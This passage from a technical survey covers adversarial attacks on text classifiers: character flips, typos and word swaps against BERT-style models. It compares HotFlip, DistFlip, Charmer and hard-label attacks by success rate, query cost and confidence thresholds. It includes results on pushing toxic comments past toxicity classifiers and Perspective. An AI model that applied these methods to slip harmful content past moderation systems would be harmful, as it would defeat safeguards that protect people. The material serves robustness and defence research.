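On a standard English keyboard, a letter has about four neighbouring letters on average, so the same text has at most about 800 keyboard-neighbour flips, or 6% of the 13,800 possible flips. An attacker can test all of them fairly easily, but they usually won't include the most damaging flip. If the 28 successful flips were spread evenly across the 13,800, the keyboard flips would include one or two of them on average, and none for about one text in five.

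All this assumes that the attacker can test flips separately and keep one that works. Without feedback, the attacker can only add more random flips to the same text and hope that the damage adds up.

### Counting flips on a toxicity classifier

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues measured how many character flips it takes to push a toxic comment's toxicity score below 0.5. They trained a classifier on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions and compared several versions of HotFlip with two simpler attackers. One chose both the position and the new character at random. The other also chose the new character at random, but placed it at the position with the highest weight in the classifier's attention layer, which weights each position in the text when the network combines them into a verdict.

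| Attack | Average flips, all comments | Average flips, without repeated profanities |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 (greedy) | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| Random position, random character | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| Position chosen by attention, random character | 70.6 | 36.09 |

The last column excludes the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities, which need many flips. On the remaining comments, random flipping took 11 times as many flips as greedy HotFlip. An average of 24.57 flips would exceed a 10% edit budget in any comment shorter than about 246 characters.

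Gil and colleagues don't describe their random attacker as testing several flips and keeping the best, so their figure reflects flips made without guidance. An attacker like Key\*, which selects random flips by score, would presumably need fewer flips.

A wider beam hardly helped on ordinary comments but made a large difference on repetitive ones. On the repetitive comments, greedy HotFlip needed about 79 flips and the beam of 10 needed about 18, as calculated from the two columns. This is probably because misspelling one copy of a word barely lowers the score while the other copies remain, so a greedy search has little information for choosing the next flip.

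Choosing positions by attention took almost 50% more flips than choosing them at random. Gil and colleagues don't explain why, but the highest weight may stay on the same character after a flip. The attacker would then keep overwriting one letter, while random flips spread the damage over many words. The network also processes the whole comment in both directions before it assigns the weights, so a high weight on a letter may reflect the words around it. The test doesn't show whether attention would help an attacker who also chose the new character well.

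HotFlip+ needed the fewest flips because it checks its gradient-based estimates. According to the appendix to *White-to-Black*, the attack keeps a beam of three texts and estimates the effect of every flip on each. When an estimate is higher than the lowest one in the beam, the attack runs the classifier on the flipped text to measure its true toxicity score. It then keeps the texts with the lowest measured scores. On ordinary comments, HotFlip+ needed about a quarter fewer flips than the beam of 10, but an attack took 2.8 times as long.

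### Training a network to imitate the attack

Gil and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the toxicity score fell below 0.15. Each flip became a training example, pairing the text before the flip with the position and new character HotFlip chose. The resulting attacker, DistFlip, predicts the next flip from a comment's text in 12 milliseconds, without computing gradients.

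The version of DistFlip trained on HotFlip+ needed 5.05 flips on average, or 1.88 when repetitive comments are excluded. The second figure is slightly better than that of HotFlip with a beam of 10, and DistFlip was 39 times faster per attack. Most of the advantage over random flipping therefore comes from knowing which letters in which words tend to matter, which an attacker can learn from other texts without a gradient for the text under attack. Toxicity is probably a favourable case, since the same few offensive words appear in many comments. The topic of a news story usually depends on a wider range of words.

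The seven altered comments printed in the paper contain 11 flips, and every one replaces a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. "Die" becomes "dke", for example, and "shut" becomes "xhjt". Gil and colleagues mention no such restriction and describe DistFlip as choosing among 96 characters, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If they did restrict the flips, an attacker who knew which keyboard neighbours to use could succeed with those alone.

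The researchers also tried DistFlip on Perspective, a Google service whose model is not public. Perspective scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.7 mean toxic, scores below 0.3 mean non-toxic, and anything between is uncertain. The researchers took 136 toxic comments, altered each until their own classifier's score fell below 0.5, and sent the results to Perspective. This is a transfer attack, since nothing from Perspective guided the flips. With an average of five flips per comment, the mean Perspective score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments no longer scored as toxic.

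That 42% is a generous measure of success because it includes comments that became merely uncertain, even if their score was still above 0.5. Counting only scores below 0.3 would be similar to requiring a confident error, but Gil and colleagues don't report that figure separately. They also didn't test Perspective on comments with five random flips, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from what DistFlip had learned rather than from misspelling in general.

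People still recognised most of the altered comments as toxic. In a separate check using a version of DistFlip trained on HotFlip with a beam of 5, annotators judged 87.6% of the altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments.

### Typing errors without a search

Ordinary typing errors can do a lot of harm if there are enough of them. The clearest early evidence comes from translation, where Belinkov and Bisk replaced one letter in every word with a keyboard neighbour. One of their systems used the same kind of character filters as the HotFlip news classifier, and its French-to-English score fell from 42.5 to 8.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. But they changed roughly a fifth of all letters, about twice HotFlip's edit budget.

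Training on these typos brought the score on similarly altered text back to 38.9. It didn't help with real human errors, where the score was 16.9 with the training and 17.4 without it. In a sample of about 40 real German errors, two-thirds were phonetic misspellings or missing letters, which Key noise doesn't produce.

Newer simulations mix several kinds of error. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduced MulTypo, a program that simulates hitting a neighbouring key, pressing an extra key, leaving out a letter and swapping two letters. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, used it to test BERT at error rates of up to 40%. At the highest rate, BERT lost 20.4% of its original accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews and 23.7% in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

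Part of the damage probably comes from how BERT splits words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A misspelled word often breaks into several unfamiliar pieces, and at the 40% rate the inputs became about 29% longer. A model that reads text as an image avoids this problem. It lost only 3.5% and 7.2% of its accuracy on the two tasks, but it was less accurate than BERT on clean text.

Heavy random edits have a similar effect on other classifiers. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 15% of the characters in tweets lowered the F1 score of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 97.5% to 76.2%. (F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the model identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.) By comparison, HotFlip's beam search fooled its news classifier on more than 90% of articles by changing about 5% of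 the characters. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

A few preset edits may not change a classifier's prediction. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then edited a few spam messages in the same ways, writing "netw0rk cust0mer" for "network customer", adding stray spaces, and ending with a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of the edits they show changed the classification from spam to non-spam.

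One spam message moved the other way. The classifier had missed it, but the character substitutions raised its spam probability from near 0 to near 1. Edits made without feedback can therefore correct errors as well as cause them. Hummel and colleagues report no success rate over the whole test set, so their result doesn't show that spam filters can withstand typos in general. They also deliberately did not search for damaging edits.

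### The same typos, carefully chosen

Adding a search makes keyboard typos far more effective. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked BERT on single sentences from film reviews, using a search that needs no gradients. They edited only the letters between a word's first and last, and left short and very common words alone. For a single edit, they tried every permitted change until the prediction flipped. For two edits, they chose as the first edit the one that left the model least confident, then tried every permitted change to the remaining words.

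One keyboard typo reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 54.3%, and two reduced it to 34.9%. The table lists approximate attack success rates calculated from the results for each kind of edit.

| Kind of edit | Success with one edit | Success with two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping two neighbouring letters | 29% | 48% |
| Deleting a letter | 34% | 56% |
| Replacing a letter with a keyboard neighbour | 40% | 61% |
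| Inserting a letter | 49% | 71% |

Tang and colleagues used sentences from the same collection of reviews. BERT lost about 40% of its accuracy with one well-chosen keyboard typo, roughly twice as much as with random typing errors at a rate of 40%. The two teams trained their models differently and allowed different errors, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The order of the rows follows the number of options each edit gives the attacker. Under these rules, a six-letter word allows three swaps, four deletions, about 16 keyboard replacements and 130 insertions. Yet insertions, with eight times as many options as keyboard typos, raised the one-edit success rate by only nine points. The earlier calculation, which assumed that successful edits were spread evenly, therefore probably underestimates the success rate of keyboard-neighbour edits. Successful edits tend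 to cluster in the few words that decide the answer, and if one misspelling of such a word works, several others probably will too.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that models which read characters or word pieces are easier to attack than models which look up whole words, because each misspelling gives them a different input. A whole-word model treats every unfamiliar spelling as the same unknown word, so 16 typos in one word may give the attacker only one distinct input to try. One keyboard typo succeeded against a whole-word model about 24% of the time, compared with 42% against a model that read individual characters.

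Keyboard typos are also easy to repair. When Pruthi and colleagues ran a spell checker over the text first, BERT's accuracy after one chosen keyboard typo rose from 54.3% to 80.0%. Training BERT on randomly misspelled reviews raised it only to 57.7%.

More recently, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested both random and chosen typos on Laya, an open model that picks an answer from a list of options. Brom fine-tuned it to sort short requests by what the user wants. The typos were neighbouring-key replacements, deletions, doubled letters and swaps. Random typos in 10% of words lowered the model's accuracy on Portuguese requests from 97.3% to 94.4%. Brom then ran a greedy search on 200 requests, each time making the typo that most reduced the probability of the original answer. One typo changed the answer on 27.5% of the requests, two on 59% and three on 77.5%.

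The two tests used different numbers of typos. With random typos in 10% of words, many short requests would have had none, while the search always made at least one. But even if only half the requests had contained a random typo, the loss among those would have been about six points, far below 27.5%.

The model's confidence in its original answer was a poor predictor of which requests would fail. Among the answers that the search changed, the median confidence before the attack was 99.99%. In one of Brom's examples, changing "existe" to "exiate" in a Portuguese question about a cat groomer made the model choose "play game" with 92% confidence, so the error would count at a confidence threshold of 0.9. In another, changing "open temperature" to "open temprature" made it choose "play music" with only 33% confidence.

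## How close can an attacker without gradients come by querying the model?

The searches that made typos so damaging to BERT and Laya used no gradients, only the probabilities that the model returned. "Black-box" covers both these searches and attacks that make the same edits to every text without querying the model. Such blind attacks are usually much weaker.

Changing an input without feedback from the classifier can achieve little. *WADBERT* (Luo and Zhao, 2026) trained several classifiers to separate malicious web requests from harmless ones, then reversed the order of the parameters in each request. On one of its two datasets, a detector built on DistilBERT became less accurate, mainly because it raised more false alarms. It caught 98.16% of malicious requests before the reversal and 97.98% after it. Two of the other detectors caught more after the reversal, so it would have given an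 attacker almost no help in getting a malicious request past these three.

### Measuring which words matter

Like TextFooler, most guided attacks first find the words that matter most and then edit them. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) built one such attack, DeepWordBug, in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*.

The simplest version of the first step replaces each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and records how far the probability of the true class falls. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" a 90% probability of being positive. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

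| Word replaced | Probability of positive | Score |
|---|---|---|
| definitely | 84% | 6 |
| my | 89% | 1 |
| favorite | 52% | 38 |
| restaurant | 87% | 3 |

DeepWordBug would misspell "favorite" first and "definitely" second. It makes each misspelling at random, by swapping two letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one, and doesn't check the effect before moving to the next word. Nearly all the queries are therefore used to score the words. A 41-word news article needs 42 queries, one for the original and one for each word.

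Gao and colleagues also tried scores that follow reading order. The head score is the change in the probability when a word is added to the words before it, and the tail score is the change when it is added to the words after it.

They compared these scores with picking words at random and picking the words with the largest gradients. The table gives the average share of the original accuracy that each attack removed across eight datasets, with up to 30 character edits per text. The first model reads whole words, while the second reads characters, so an attacker targeting the second ranks and replaces individual characters.

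| Model | Random choice | Largest gradient | Replacement score | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM | 6.8% | 16.5% | 63.0% | 68.1% |
| Character-level convolutional network | 11.0% | 22.1% | 48.6% | 31.8% |

The replacement score beat the gradient on every dataset except a collection of spam emails that the character-level model classified. This doesn't mean that a black-box attacker is stronger than a white-box one, because a white-box attacker could use the replacement score too. All the attackers also made the same kinds of random edits, so the gradient attacker never used gradients to choose letters, which HotFlip does. The size of a gradient shows how sensitive the model is to a tiny change in a word's embedding, while the replacement score measures the effect of removing the word. A misspelling has the same effect as removal on a model that treats unfamiliar spellings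 as unknown.

Some of the numbers are doubtful. For the word-level model on AG's News, Gao and colleagues report 48.5% accuracy under the gradient attack. That is a loss of 46%, but they list the loss as 10%. If the accuracy is right, the gradient attack's average loss in the table should be 21%.

The result for random choice on the same dataset is also hard to explain. The articles average 41 words, so 30 misspellings would affect almost three-quarters of the words in an average article, yet accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.3%. The measured scores clearly helped, since they beat random choice on all eight datasets, but their advantage may be smaller than the averages suggest.

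The score also has to suit the model. On the character-level network, the attack using the head score removed 11.05% of the accuracy, no more than random choice did. This network processes the whole text at once, so the attacker probably learns little about it from the order of reading.

### Testing every character in a few places

DeepWordBug uses the model's answers only to rank words. An attacker with more queries can also use the answers to choose the character. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced Charmer, which does both, in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*.

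Charmer can insert, delete or replace a character. A text of 200 characters has 401 places for an edit, counting the characters, the gaps between them and the two ends. The AG's News articles in this test use 82 different characters. With deletion as one more option, the attacker has 401 × 83 = 33,283 combinations for a single edit, a few of which give the same text.

Charmer cuts this number in two stages:

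1. It puts a space in each of the 401 places, or deletes the space if there already is one, and measures the effect. This takes 401 queries.
2. It keeps the 20 places where the effect was largest and tries all 83 options in each. This takes 20 × 83 = 1,660 queries.

The attacker makes the best edit found and repeats both stages on the new text, so the search is greedy. Each edit takes about 2,060 queries, a sixteenth of the full number. Charmer works like the gradient attacks that shortlist candidates before testing them, except that it uses queries to make the shortlist.

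Charmer is designed to shrink the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. It stops when the margin reaches zero, so any misclassification counts as a success, with no confidence threshold.

A shortlist can miss a place where a space does little harm but another character would do a lot. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked this on film-review sentences that had 214 places on average. Allowing a single edit, they compared shortlists of different lengths with a search of every place. The success rate rose as the shortlist grew, but only slightly beyond 20 places. Choosing the places at random worked much worse.

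### Charmer beside attacks that use gradients

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer and older attacks against the same BERT classifiers. Two of the older attacks, GBDA and TextGrad, use gradients to optimise many word replacements together. CWBA also uses gradients but limits how many characters may change.

TextBugger, an attack from the same period as DeepWordBug, can use gradients to select words, and it then tries a random sample of typos and keeps the best. It also exploits characters that BERT doesn't recognise. Almost half of its altered news articles contained something that BERT could represent only as "unknown".

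The edit distance in the table is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. The figures are averages.

| Attack | What it mainly edits | AG's News: success | AG's News: edit distance | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA (gradients) | Words | 42.1% | 17.8 | 83.4% | 12.2 |
| TextGrad (gradients) | Words | 85.9% | 55.4 | 94.0% | 21.6 |
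| CWBA (gradients) | Characters | 86.7% | 15.7 | 72.9% | 8.6 |
| TextFooler | Words | 79.0% | 53.2 | 95.2% | 17.2 |
| TextBugger | Characters | 50.9% | 19.8 | 68.5% | 6.0 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 60.5% | 11.8 | 81.4% | 3.7 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' search | Characters | 90.0% | 6.3 | 90.9% | 2.2 |
| Charmer | Characters | 98.5% | 3.7 | 100% | 1.5 |

Charmer had the highest success rate and made the fewest edits on both datasets. It could make up to 20 edits in a news article and 10 in a film review, but seldom needed that many.

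The comparison with GBDA and TextGrad is uneven, however, because those attacks replace whole words. Replacing a word usually changes several characters, so a word attack will have a larger edit distance even if it changes only one or two words. GBDA and TextGrad are also designed to keep the text fluent, while Charmer can write "StuJdy" for "Study". Some of Charmer's advantage therefore comes from being allowed to misspell words.

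CWBA is a fairer comparison because it is a white-box attack with a limit on character changes. Charmer beat it by about 12 points on news and 27 on film reviews. But CWBA chooses its edits through word pieces and needed more than four times as many character changes as Charmer on news, so its weaker results may show only that it uses gradients poorly.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues provide better evidence with Charmer, their character attack. They also tried gradient-based versions of it and found that these performed worse than querying.

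BERT's tokenization helps to explain this. HotFlip needs an embedding for each character, but BERT has one for each word piece. Changing one letter can replace one piece with three others, and there is no derivative for the letter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that HotFlip's method works only on models that take characters as input. A white-box attacker who wants to misspell words against BERT has to work around the lack of character gradients or test the misspellings on the model.

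### Does the edited text still mean the same?

Charmer's success rates may include edits that changed the correct answer, because Charmer, unlike HotFlip, can turn one known word into another. On MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, Charmer succeeded on every example. In one sentence, which said that articles on a website "are not able to be searched", Charmer changed "not" to "Got". This removed the negation, so a reader might reasonably change the answer too.

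Abad Rocamora and colleagues also evaluated Charmer under stricter rules, which earlier researchers had used to test defences against typos. Like the search of Pruthi and colleagues, Charmer could not change short words or the first or last letter of any word. It was also limited to one edit per word and to lowercase English letters.

The rules lowered the success rate on film reviews from 100% to only 96.7% against BERT with no defence. The rate fell from 100% to 70.3% when BERT was protected by the spelling corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, and from 100% to 0.96% with a 2020 defence that groups similar spellings and gives BERT one code for the whole group.

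When the researchers dropped only the rule about lowercase letters, success against the 2020 defence rose from 0.96% to 98.1%. The attacker could now put spaces and punctuation inside words, which the defences handled poorly. The corrector, for example, read "ch rming" as "cold running". The attacker's access to the model stayed the same, so the rule about permitted characters alone made a difference of 97 percentage points. Few comparisons between white-box and black-box attacks show a gap anywhere near that size, and if one side can make edits that the other can't, the comparison may mostly measure the effect of that difference in rules.

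### When the model returns only a label

A hard-label attacker would learn almost nothing from Charmer's first stage, because nearly all of the 401 test edits to a news article would leave the label unchanged.

How much the missing scores matter depends on how many edits the text needs. A single edit fooled an ordinary BERT classifier on 64% of the film-review sentences. A hard-label attacker could find such an edit by trying every possibility until the label changes. The average sentence has 214 places to edit and 56 options for each, so this would take at most about 12,000 queries. Charmer needs about 1,330, so the attack without scores takes at most about nine times as many queries.

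There are about 72 million possible pairs of edits. A score-based attacker can recognize a good first edit because it lowers the true class's probability, and then look for a second. A hard-label attacker can't tell a good first edit from a useless one, so most hard-label attacks start with a badly damaged text and work backwards.

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, tested such attacks under tight limits. The attacker could send 1,000 queries and change at most 10% of the words, and had to keep an automatic measure of similarity in meaning at 0.9 or above. The researchers noticed that different attacks succeed on different texts, so they ran three in sequence within the same 1,000 queries. They chose the order on a local model and kept it fixed.

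Against DistilBERT, the combination succeeded on 36.8% of AG's News articles, 44.8% of film reviews, 61.2% of Yahoo questions and 75.1% of Yelp reviews. It beat the best single attack by 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

Success rates rise to some extent with text length. An attacker can change four words in an average news item of 43 words, 13 in a Yelp review of 133 words, and none in a sentence of fewer than ten words.

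The gap between 36.8% here and Charmer's 98.5% on AG's News doesn't measure the effect of losing the scores, because the target models differ and Charmer edits characters, uses far more queries and doesn't have to meet a similarity limit. The hard-label results of Guo and colleagues are more informative. Their attackers used a tenth of the queries but changed far more words, and succeeded more than twice as often on AG's News. The target models differ here too (BERT and DistilBERT), but the results suggest that hard-label attackers make up for the missing scores largely by damaging more of the text.

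### How many queries is realistic?

The Charmer paper describes its attack as efficient, and on the researchers' own computer it took an average of 8.7 seconds per news article, compared with 8.0 seconds for TextGrad. But at 2,060 queries per edit and 3.7 edits, attacking a 200-character article takes about 7,600 queries. A faster version that tests only the best place needs about 480 queries per edit, or roughly 2,300 in total, and still succeeded on 95.9% of articles.

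These query counts are far above the limits other researchers set. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries, and Guo and colleagues only 300, which is too few for Charmer to finish testing the 401 places where it could make its first edit.

Word attacks need fewer queries because they have fewer places to test. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked DistilBERT on IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words. The usual method removes one word at a time to find the most important ones, then tries synonyms for them. It succeeded on 99% of the reviews, with an average of 425 queries per review. About half of those queries would have been used to remove each word once, before the attacker tried any synonyms.

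Belde and colleagues reduced the number of queries by removing whole sentences first. In a review with 12 sentences of 18 words each, finding the most important sentence takes 12 queries and finding the most important word in it takes 18, for a total of 30 instead of 216. The attacker has to repeat part of the search for later words, so the average fell by only 15%, from 425 queries to 362, with a success rate of 98%.

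A method that simply kept halving the text did worse than the usual one, with an average of 484 queries. An important word can be hard to find this way if the rest of its half matters little.

An attacker limited to 362 queries per text would succeed less than 98% of the time, because 362 is an average and some texts need far more. Belde and colleagues also average only over successful attacks, as is common. If an attack fools half the texts after 100 queries each and stops after 2,000 queries on each of the rest, its reported average is 100, although the attacker sent an average of 1,050 per text.

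Success rates are therefore comparable only under the same limit, as TextFooler's results with 100, 200 and 300 queries showed.

Comparing query counts between white-box and black-box attacks is even less useful, because a white-box attacker can query a private copy of the model without fees, limits or detection.

### When gradients decide whether the attack succeeds

A white-box attacker can also run Charmer, since 7,600 queries to a private copy of the model take about nine seconds of computing. On those articles, with the same edits, a white-box attacker can therefore achieve at least Charmer's 98.5% on BERT, and gradients could add at most 1.5 points.

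A black-box attacker's success rate depends on the query budget. With several thousand queries per article and access to the probabilities, the attacker can also run Charmer and get the same success rate as a white-box attacker. With 100 queries, the attacker would have to use something like DeepWordBug, which succeeded on 60.5% of the articles and made about three times as many edits as Charmer. On these figures, having the model's parameters would raise the success rate by about 38 percentage points over an attacker limited to 100 queries. Most of that advantage would come from being able to test unlimited edits privately, which doesn't require computing gradients.

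Gradients become decisive when there are too many candidates to test, even on a private copy of the model. Charmer has only 83 options at each position, but an attack that can insert any word piece from a model's vocabulary has tens of thousands, and if it needs 20 insertions, it has to repeat the search for each one. For misspelling a short text, gradients mainly save computing time. In the HotFlip timing experiment, the exact search was far slower than the gradient search, but both fooled the classifier every time.

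## Why is a confident error harder to cause than a bare error?

An error that meets a confidence threshold of 0.9 also meets every lower threshold and counts as a bare error. The success rate of the best possible attack, which tries every permitted combination of edits, therefore can't increase as the threshold rises.

How far an attack's success rate falls under a confidence threshold depends partly on when the attack stops. Most attacks on text stop as soon as the label changes. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ADDMU* that this leaves most adversarial examples close to the decision boundary, where the top two classes have equal probabilities. Counting how many of these examples exceed 0.9 confidence would understate what the attacker could do with a few more edits. Yin and colleagues instead continue the search until the wrong class reaches a set probability, and call the results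 far-boundary examples.

### The extra distance

Edits change the logits, so it helps to express the threshold in logits too. Let p be the probability of the wrong class. Softmax uses the same divisor for every class, so dividing p by 1 − p cancels it and leaves the odds of the wrong class:

p / (1 − p) = e^(wrong logit) / (sum of e^(logit) over the other classes)

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the log-odds:

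ln(p / (1 − p)) = wrong logit − log-sum-exp of the other logits

The log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the sum in the first formula. With two classes, it is the logit of the right class. Because the log-odds rise with p, the wrong class reaches probability τ exactly when its logit exceeds the log-sum-exp of the others by ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

| Threshold τ | Odds needed | Lead needed, in logits |
|---|---|---|
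| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 2.40 logits, which is more than going from 0.5 to 0.9.

The extra 2.20 logits needed for a confident error matter most on texts that the model was unsure about. If a two-class model starts 57% sure of the right class, the attacker has to shift the logit difference by 0.28 to reach the decision boundary and by 2.48 to reach 0.9 confidence in the wrong class, almost nine times as far. If the model starts 99.99% sure, the distances are 9.21 and 11.41, so the threshold adds only 24%.

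### A sequence of edits

In this invented example, a two-class model initially assigns a probability of 98.2% to the right class, so the log-odds of the wrong class are −4. The attacker makes the best available edit at each step, and each edit raises those log-odds by less than the one before.

| Edit | Gain in log-odds | Log-odds of the wrong class | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
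| None | – | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 1.2 | −1.3 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 75.0% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 83.2% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 90.9% |

The label changes at the fourth edit, but the wrong class doesn't reach 90% until the eighth. Reaching 90% takes twice as many edits, although the distance is only 55% greater (6.2 instead of 4). If every edit had added 1.1, the attacker would have needed four edits to change the label and six to reach 90%, so the other two edits are due to the shrinking gains.

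An attacker whose edits gain half as much gains only 3.15 in eight edits and reaches neither goal, so the threshold makes no difference on this text. An attacker whose edits gain 80% as much changes the label at the fifth edit but ends at 74% confidence, so the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.9. In general, a threshold makes attacks fail on texts where the edit budget is enough to cross the boundary but not enough to cover the extra distance. Raising the threshold can therefore widen or narrow the gap between a strong attacker and a weak one, depending on how many such texts each of them has.

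The probabilities rise slowly at first, quickly near the boundary, and slowly again after it. The first edit raises the log-odds the most but raises the probability by less than six percentage points, while the third raises it by 21. The last edit adds less than three points, partly because it is weaker and partly because the curve is flattening.

Yin and colleagues give three real examples. Each percentage below is the model's confidence in its predicted class, which is correct before the attack and wrong after it.

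| Text | Before | Attack that stops at the first label change | Attack that continues to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment by a football fan | 100% | 57%, after "rock" becomes "trembles" | 95%, after "still" also becomes "again" |
| News of a Cisco research centre | 71% | 63%, after "company" becomes "firm" | 95%, after three different replacements |
| News of a video game awards show | 93% | 57%, after "Video" becomes "tv" | 90%, after "Game" becomes "play" instead |

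In the football comment, the wrong class started with a probability of no more than 0.5%, allowing for rounding. The first replacement therefore raised its log-odds by at least 5.6, and the second raised them by 2.7. But in the awards story, one replacement was enough for either a bare error or a confident one, though the replacement was different. Yin and colleagues chose these texts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each pattern occurs.

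### Why later edits gain less

An attacker who makes the best edit first has only weaker ones left, so each further edit would gain less even if every edit had a fixed effect.

An edit's effect also depends on the other edits. If a classifier labels a review positive mainly because of the word "favorite", misspelling that word removes most of the evidence, and misspelling it again removes little more. This pattern is an example of submodularity, which means that an edit gains at least as much when added to a small set of edits as when added to a larger set that contains the small one. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that, under certain conditions, this property holds for two simplified text classifiers: a convolutional network without a softmax and a recurrent network that carries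 a single number from word to word.

Larger networks don't always follow this rule. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports an exception in BERT trained on film reviews. Changing one word to "get" raised the probability of the wrong class more after another word had been changed to "cinema" than it did alone. Comparing probabilities could be misleading, because near zero, equal gains in log-odds add more probability each time. But converting the paper's figures to log-odds still gives a larger gain after "cinema" (0.16) than alone (0.11), so the exception is real. It is also tiny, and the probability of the wrong class stayed near 0.003%, so it is weak evidence about edits made near the decision boundary or beyond it.

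Limits on edits also make a confident error harder to cause. HotFlip allowed one change per word, so after misspelling the most important word, the attacker had to move on to a less important one. An attacker can also run out of edits after crossing the decision boundary but before reaching the confidence threshold, as happened to the one who ended at 74%.

Yin and colleagues found little sign that the extra edits damaged the meaning. Crowd workers rated how well the altered texts kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. For film-review sentences, the average rating was 3.96 when the attack stopped at the first label change and 3.90 when it continued to a confidence of 0.9. For Yelp reviews, the ratings were 4.11 and 4.08.

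### Why greedy search suffers more

Greedy search can't undo a poor edit, and a longer sequence gives it more chances to make one. Suppose that in the worked example a greedy search loses 0.1 in log-odds over the first four edits and 0.4 over all eight, compared with the sequence in the table. It still changes the label at the fourth edit, with log-odds of 0.4. After eight edits its log-odds are only 1.9, a confidence of 87%, so it misses the 0.9 threshold that the sequence in the table reaches. Without a threshold, both would count as successes. This probably helps to explain why greedy search fell furthest behind beam search at high thresholds in the HotFlip experiment.

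If the gains are submodular and no edit reduces the gain, greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain, as Lei and colleagues note. If the best eight edits gain 6.3 in log-odds, greedy search is guaranteed a gain of just under 4.0. In the worst case, a greedy attacker could therefore fail to change the label on a text that the best attack pushes past 0.9 confidence. Lei and colleagues also proved that finding the best set of edits is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly on every text.

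Beam search helps by keeping alternatives. In the Cisco story, "firm" was the first edit to change the label, but it is not among the three edits that raised the model's confidence to 95%. A greedy search that chose "firm" would have had to continue from there. *BeamAttack* (2023), a paper on word-swapping attacks, likewise argues that greedy search gets stuck and replaces more words than necessary.

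A beam can still fill up with poor candidates at the start, which also hurts the later steps, according to *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021). One remedy is to let the attacker undo edits. Liu and colleagues designed a search for word-swapping attacks that can add, remove or change a replacement at each step. A greedy version that could only add replacements had consistently lower success rates. Those tests counted bare misclassifications, so they don't show how much the advantage grows with the confidence threshold.

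A hard-label attacker could not tell that edits five to eight in the worked example had helped, because the predicted class stays the same.

### More than two classes

With two classes, lowering the probability of the correct class raises the probability of the wrong one by the same amount. When there are more classes, that increase can be split among several wrong ones.

In the invented logits for the Soweto story, World had 2.0, Science/Technology 1.0, Business 0.5 and Sports 0.1. Suppose an attacker finds edits that lower only the logit for World. Even if the probability of World fell to zero, the other three classes would keep the same proportions to one another, and Science/Technology would get 49.7%. That is a bare misclassification, with confidence below even a threshold of 0.5. To reach 0.9, the attacker would also have to raise the logit for Science/Technology by 2.2 without changing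 those for Business and Sports.

HotFlip looks for edits that increase the loss on the correct class, and that loss depends only on the correct class's probability. An edit that raises the Business and Science/Technology logits equally can increase this loss a lot. If the attacker keeps making such edits, the loss keeps rising, but the gap between the two logits stays at 0.5. Science/Technology levels off at about 62% and Business at about 38%, so neither reaches 90%.

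An attacker who needs a confident error should therefore choose one wrong class and rank edits by how much they raise its log-odds. The best class may not be obvious at the start, since the one that most easily reaches 40% may be hard to raise to 90%. Trying all three wrong classes in turn would roughly triple the work.

### The margin in image attacks

Attacks on image classifiers included a similar requirement before HotFlip did. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for a small change to an image that also makes this quantity as low as possible:

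max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ)

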